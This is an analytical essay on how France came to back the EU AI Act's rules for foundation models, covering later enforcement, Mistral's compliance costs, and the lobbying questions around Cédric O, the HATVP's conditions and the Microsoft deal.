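France was now the last government holding out, according to anonymous sources in Insurance Journal's *France Now Backing EU AI Rules Ahead of Bloc Endorsement* (2024). On the day of the vote, an EU diplomatic source said that France would support the Act on "strict conditions", namely that the law balance transparency with business secrecy and that its duties for high-risk systems not cause an administrative overload. That afternoon the ambassadors in Coreper approved the text unanimously.

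The French economy ministry said its position had become favourable "because we have been heard". According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold, a mention of business secrecy in a recital, and attention to that secrecy in later Commission acts. A source also told Agence Europe that a declaration accompanied the agreement and met some governments' wishes.

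These were small gains. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and a declaration alongside a law does not change its text. Parliament's negotiators had already proposed the updates in November. Article 51 requires an update only "when necessary" and sets no timetable. An update need not favour developers, because better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computing, which is an argument for a lower threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026.

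The text changed very little between December and February. Agence Europe's source said there were few last-minute changes and that the definition of models with systemic risk had stayed the same. France voted for essentially the deal that Macron had criticised in Toulouse. It was also looking ahead to how the Commission would apply the rules. After the vote it offered to host the AI Office, and the economy ministry said it intended to be "very closely involved" in the office's work.

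### The duties since August 2025

The Act's duties for foundation models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

In 2023 Mistral could expect to stay in the lower tier for a while, but that is no longer safe to assume. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company used tens of megawatts to train its models and that one AI chip drew about two kilowatts. At that rate, twenty megawatts would power 10,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for recent chips, together they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

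Mensch testified under oath at that hearing, on 12 May, and gave the most concrete evidence available from the company on the work compliance requires. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that Mistral had "pas moins de cinq personnes" (no fewer than five people) working on compliance with the AI Act, data protection law and copyright law. He called this "jouable" (manageable) for a company of Mistral's size, though tiresome. Five people were roughly 0.5% of its staff of about 1,000.

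He was more worried about new founders. He said they would be afraid of the rules and want to leave for the United States, and that France was already losing many entrepreneurs this way. He also argued that regulation favours large companies because only they can absorb the cost. Mistral started with about fifteen people, so a team of five would have been a third of its staff.

Mensch's testimony supports the general argument about fixed costs better than it supports the case against the model rules. He gave no figures for departing founders and said the main burden was the lack of a single European market, with different labour and tax law in each country. He complained that 27 national bodies enforce the digital rules, but the Commission alone enforces the duties on GPAI models. Most new AI companies build on existing models and are not subject to those duties. The duties would affect the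 founders he described mainly if they wanted to train a large model themselves, as Mistral did.

### The 2026 revision

The EU has since revised the Act to make it easier to apply, but the changes mostly eased parts of the law other than the rules for models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, the burden had been "heavier than expected" because of late technical standards for high-risk systems and delays in setting up national authorities. The high-risk rules regulate uses of AI, the approach the joint paper had recommended instead of rules for models.

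The negotiations followed the same pattern. Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the talks broke down in April over AI in products such as medical devices and toys, with Germany pressing for relief for its industry. The governments and Parliament had already agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's edition of the revised Act marks amended passages, and Articles 51, 53 and 101 have no such marks. The AI Office even gained sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

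The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model developers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

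The best-known inquiries so far concern American companies. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Researchers and civil society groups, including the French organisation CeSIA, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full and argued that doing so would benefit European companies.

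France has put more of its public effort into getting companies to use AI. Its "Osez l'IA" (Dare to do AI) plan of July 2025 aims for all large companies and 80% of small and medium-sized ones to use the technology by 2030. Macron has since said that the United States and China lead in language models and that Europe should speed up adoption and do better in cloud services and applications, as Science|Business reported. He still wants Europe to catch up, but his argument for how to do so no longer depends on exempting model developers from the AI Act.

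## Mistral's lobbying, Cédric O and the Microsoft deal

Mistral stood to gain from the position France took in November 2023, and its public-affairs adviser, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until May 2022. Critics concluded that the company had shaped the government's position. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some also suspected that it had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Public documents show which jobs O held and which officials he was not allowed to approach, but not whom he spoke to.

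### From minister to shareholder

O was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, and his biography on the website of the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, describes him as a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche. After the campaign, he advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy, and in March 2019 he became secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister's post. He left office on 20 May 2022, so he was a minister for most of France's Council presidency, when French officials were working on duties for general-purpose AI.

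In July 2022 O founded a consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and he is its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Mistral was founded on 28 April 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, named only two co-founders, both researchers, when he testified to an Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026, but O's biography calls him a "non-executive co-founder". The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, introduced O as a co-founder who held his shares through Nopeunteo and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. O did not dispute this. He therefore had a role and a financial interest in Mistral throughout the dispute over foundation models.

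The French state had invested in the company too. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds but kept the amounts confidential, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

### Lobbying in Paris and Brussels

Mistral, a company with 22 employees, quickly gained access to senior officials. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, to discuss generative AI. Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported these contacts, treats the dinner as highly effective lobbying and quotes a post by Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, who was amazed to "see the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that" a week after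 he had spoken. The quotation does not identify the announcement, so it does not show that the dinner was connected to the AI Act.

O also initiated the open letter against the Act that 150 companies signed in June 2023, together with René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia. In September, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's government set up a committee to advise it on generative AI, with O and Mensch among the members. This gave Mistral a formal channel to the government, though the committee also included people from much larger companies: Meta, Google, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes.

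### Mensch's argument and the French position

Mensch set out Mistral's case in a long post on X on 16 November 2023, two days before the joint paper. He argued that the Act had begun as a product safety law and should remain one. He said that if the law regulated applications, the companies building them would demand safe models, and model developers would compete to supply them. He called the effect of a two-tier system "catastrophic" because only established companies could afford the lawyers they would need to develop upper-tier models.

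The joint paper matched Mensch's argument on the main points, that the law should regulate uses and have no separate tier for powerful models. Mensch opposed tiers because he worried about the cost of growing into the upper one, while the three governments worried about customers' trust in small developers. Unlike the governments, Mensch also proposed a fallback. If lawmakers insisted on tiers, he wanted them to classify models by testing their capabilities or, failing that, by the computing power used in training.

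Mensch's post cannot have caused the French objections, because government representatives had raised them in Brussels a week earlier. Private lobbying could have started sooner, but the two texts could also agree because the company and the government reached the same view separately.

Mistral's and France's positions matched again in early 2024. Mensch said in an interview that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, and France made protecting such secrets a condition of its support for the final text. Although the final Act still had two tiers, Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", a much milder verdict than "catastrophic".

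### What O was allowed to do

Former ministers in France need an opinion from the HATVP, the authority that oversees conflicts of interest in public life, before they take paid work in a company within three years of leaving office. O asked for one before he set up his consulting firm. In the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority approved the plan on several conditions. O could not:

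- work for, advise or buy shares in a private company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, dealt with its contracts or proposed official decisions about it;
- work for or approach the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025;
- approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former members of his own staff and of certain other ministers' staffs who still held public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.

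The condition on shares also covered companies closely tied to one that O had dealt with, but not the technology sector as a whole. Corporate Europe Observatory is therefore wrong that the HATVP forbade him to own shares in tech companies. Mistral was founded eleven months after he left office, so he could not have made decisions about it as a minister.

The limits on lobbying were much stricter. O could not approach the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, under whom he had served. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had joined the government after O left, but O could not approach his ministry either. These two ministers argued France's case most often. The conditions did not cover Commission officials or members of the European Parliament, so O was free to lobby them. The conditions also did not mention the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution.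 O could have spoken to Macron about the AI Act without breaking the letter of the conditions, but not to any of Macron's advisers who had once been on O's staff.

It is less clear whether O had to report his role at Mistral. In its opinion, the HATVP only "suggests" that he consult it before taking a stake in a digital company. But it required a new request for any new professional activity, because its approval covered only the consulting business he had described. O could argue that advising Mistral through Nopeunteo was part of that business, while a critic could reply that co-founding a company is different from advising a client.

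O did consult the authority about other jobs. In the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2023), it refused to let him join the board of Atos, a French IT group, because his office had given its view on state subsidies to the company. A year later, in *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), it let him join the board of the consulting firm Artefact but repeated that he could not approach his former departments or government colleagues in his new job. This reminder came two days before France and other governments objected to the rules for foundation models. *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) concerns an education company that he founded later, and none of the three opinions is about Mistral.

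### The Senate and the HATVP's file

The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised O's role during questions to the government on 20 December 2023, less than two weeks after the deal on the Act. She said that O had influenced France's position and tried to weaken the European rules, which made him the best advocate of the American giants (Sénat, 2023). She asked how a former minister with a stake in Mistral could sit on a committee that advised the government on AI, and said he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP.

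Barrot replied that conflicts of interest were a matter for the HATVP and that he could not let anyone claim private interests had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to everyone concerned and been guided only by the general interest. Morin-Desailly told him he was defending the indefensible, and every group except the president's party applauded her. A breach of the lobbying conditions would have required a meeting or message between O and an official he could not approach, and neither speaker mentioned a particular one.

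Morin-Desailly also referred to press reports that O had become spectacularly rich. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that his Mistral shares had reportedly "earned" him €23 million. The word is misleading, because shares in an unlisted company bring in money only when the owner sells them or receives a dividend. Mistral was valued at about €2 billion in its December 2023 funding round, so a €23 million stake would have been a little over 1%. Even if he had not sold any shares, a stake of that value gave him a strong personal reason to care about the company's costs.

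In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O, but it has not announced an outcome. In February 2026 Latombe asked the HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company. Latombe did not name O, but the description fits only him. He said the HATVP's decisions in such cases could seem too permissive.

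In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa neither defended nor criticised O. He answered that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce the conditions it set. A recent inspection plan was meant to improve enforcement. He said that the authority forbids fewer than 10% of moves between public and private jobs and approves 75% with conditions. The system therefore depends mostly on conditions that the authority's president considered hard to enforce, so the lack of a finding against O does little to show whether he complied.

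### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after EU governments had approved the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership. Mistral would train models on Microsoft's computers and sell them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. At the December valuation, that was about 0.75% of the company, less than O's reported stake. On the same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most powerful model, which was not free to download, unlike Mistral 7B.

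Members of the European and French parliaments were angry because France had defended looser rules as a way to help a European company compete with the American ones. Green members of the European Parliament asked two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the EU's rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The French government denied knowing about the deal in advance.

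The talks with Microsoft almost certainly overlapped with Mistral's lobbying. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the partnership resulted from "some months of work", and MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating while it lobbied fiercely for softer rules. Smith gave no starting date, but talks lasting more than eleven weeks would have begun before the 8 December 2023 deal on the Act, and talks lasting more than fourteen would have begun before the joint paper. Even two months of talks would have covered all of January, when France was still trying to change the text.

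The evidence that Mistral acted for Microsoft is much weaker. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, many people involved in the Act noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations. In this account, Mistral had done their "dirty work". But large companies may lobby less because someone else is already making their case, without any agreement between them. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Mensch had publicly attacked them for favouring established companies. Nobody has produced evidence of a payment, instruction or message showing that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

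The suspicion also predated the deal. When Morin-Desailly accused O in December of helping American companies, she cited Mistral's American investors and his support, as a minister, for hosting French health data with Microsoft. These facts explain why the announcement seemed to confirm what O's critics already believed, but they are not evidence about what Microsoft and Mistral agreed in 2023.

No public evidence contradicts the French government's denial. Bpifrance, a shareholder in Mistral, could have heard about the talks, but small investors do not always learn about a commercial negotiation before it ends. O may have known about the deal as an adviser to the company, but he no longer worked for the government.

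In May 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules. The European Commission said it would also look at the agreement but has published no finding against it. The British decision makes it less likely that Microsoft controlled Mistral after the deal, but it does not rule out that they cooperated as independent companies that wanted the same thing from lawmakers.

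### O's defence under oath

O answered some of the criticism on 13 May 2026, when he testified before the inquiry on France's digital dependence. The rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, said O's position seemed to have changed between his time in government and his work for Mistral. He replied that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations to prove it. Nobody asked him about the HATVP's file or Microsoft.

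Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts Cédric O's later views with his remark at a New York technology conference in 2022, while he was still a minister: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was speaking about AI and said he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States. However, the Act under discussion at the time mostly regulated uses of AI, and O still supports that part of it. He told the inquiry that the original version was very balanced. He regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, even though they would apply to his new company, which makes AI products for children's education. He objected only to rules that depend on how powerful a model is, and said he would accept strict duties for companies with very large numbers of users.

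His views may therefore have been more consistent than his critics claim, but his account of the dates was wrong. He said that the rules he objected to had entered the text in September 2023. Parliament had already adopted duties for all foundation models in June, regulating models rather than uses, and the letter that O helped to start criticised its text that month. His date is closer for the tier based on computing power, which Spain outlined in October.

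O also said that a developer must "solliciter une autorisation" (request authorisation) once a model's training passes a certain level of computing power. The Act requires the developer only to notify the Commission, not to get permission to train or release the model. The difference matters for his argument about small companies because waiting for a permit could delay a new developer in a way that notifying the Commission does not. When Chatelain asked him which articles caused the problem, he could not remember.

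### Did the government need persuading?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying by Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". The French government may instead have already believed what Mistral was telling it. Barrot was calling for French and European models in April 2023, the month Mistral was founded. Macron and his ministers, who had included O, had spent years trying to build up French technology companies. Some of the agreement between Mistral and the government may therefore come from policies that O helped make before he joined the company.

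This explains France's goal better than its position on the law. In December 2022 France voted for a Council text that extended some duties to general-purpose AI, and there is no public record of it rejecting binding rules for models before Mistral existed. It changed its position in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, while Parliament was writing stricter rules and Mistral was growing. Any of these could have changed the government's mind, but they happened too close together for the dates alone to show which did.

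*Portes tournantes*, the Observatoire des multinationales' study of 528 moves between public and private jobs, argues that such moves create a common outlook, so companies may no longer need to persuade officials at all. It found that 71% of those who left public office took jobs that involved lobbying. The argument is plausible for O, who knew the president, the ministries and the policy from the inside. But it is difficult to test, because it treats agreement between a company and a government as a sign of influence even when no lobbying took place.

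Mistral's existence alone could also influence the government. In 2022 France had no start-up that the rules for large models might slow down, but by the end of 2023 it had one worth about €2 billion, in which the state had invested. Macron used Mistral as his example of what Europe might lose when he criticised the Act in Toulouse that December.
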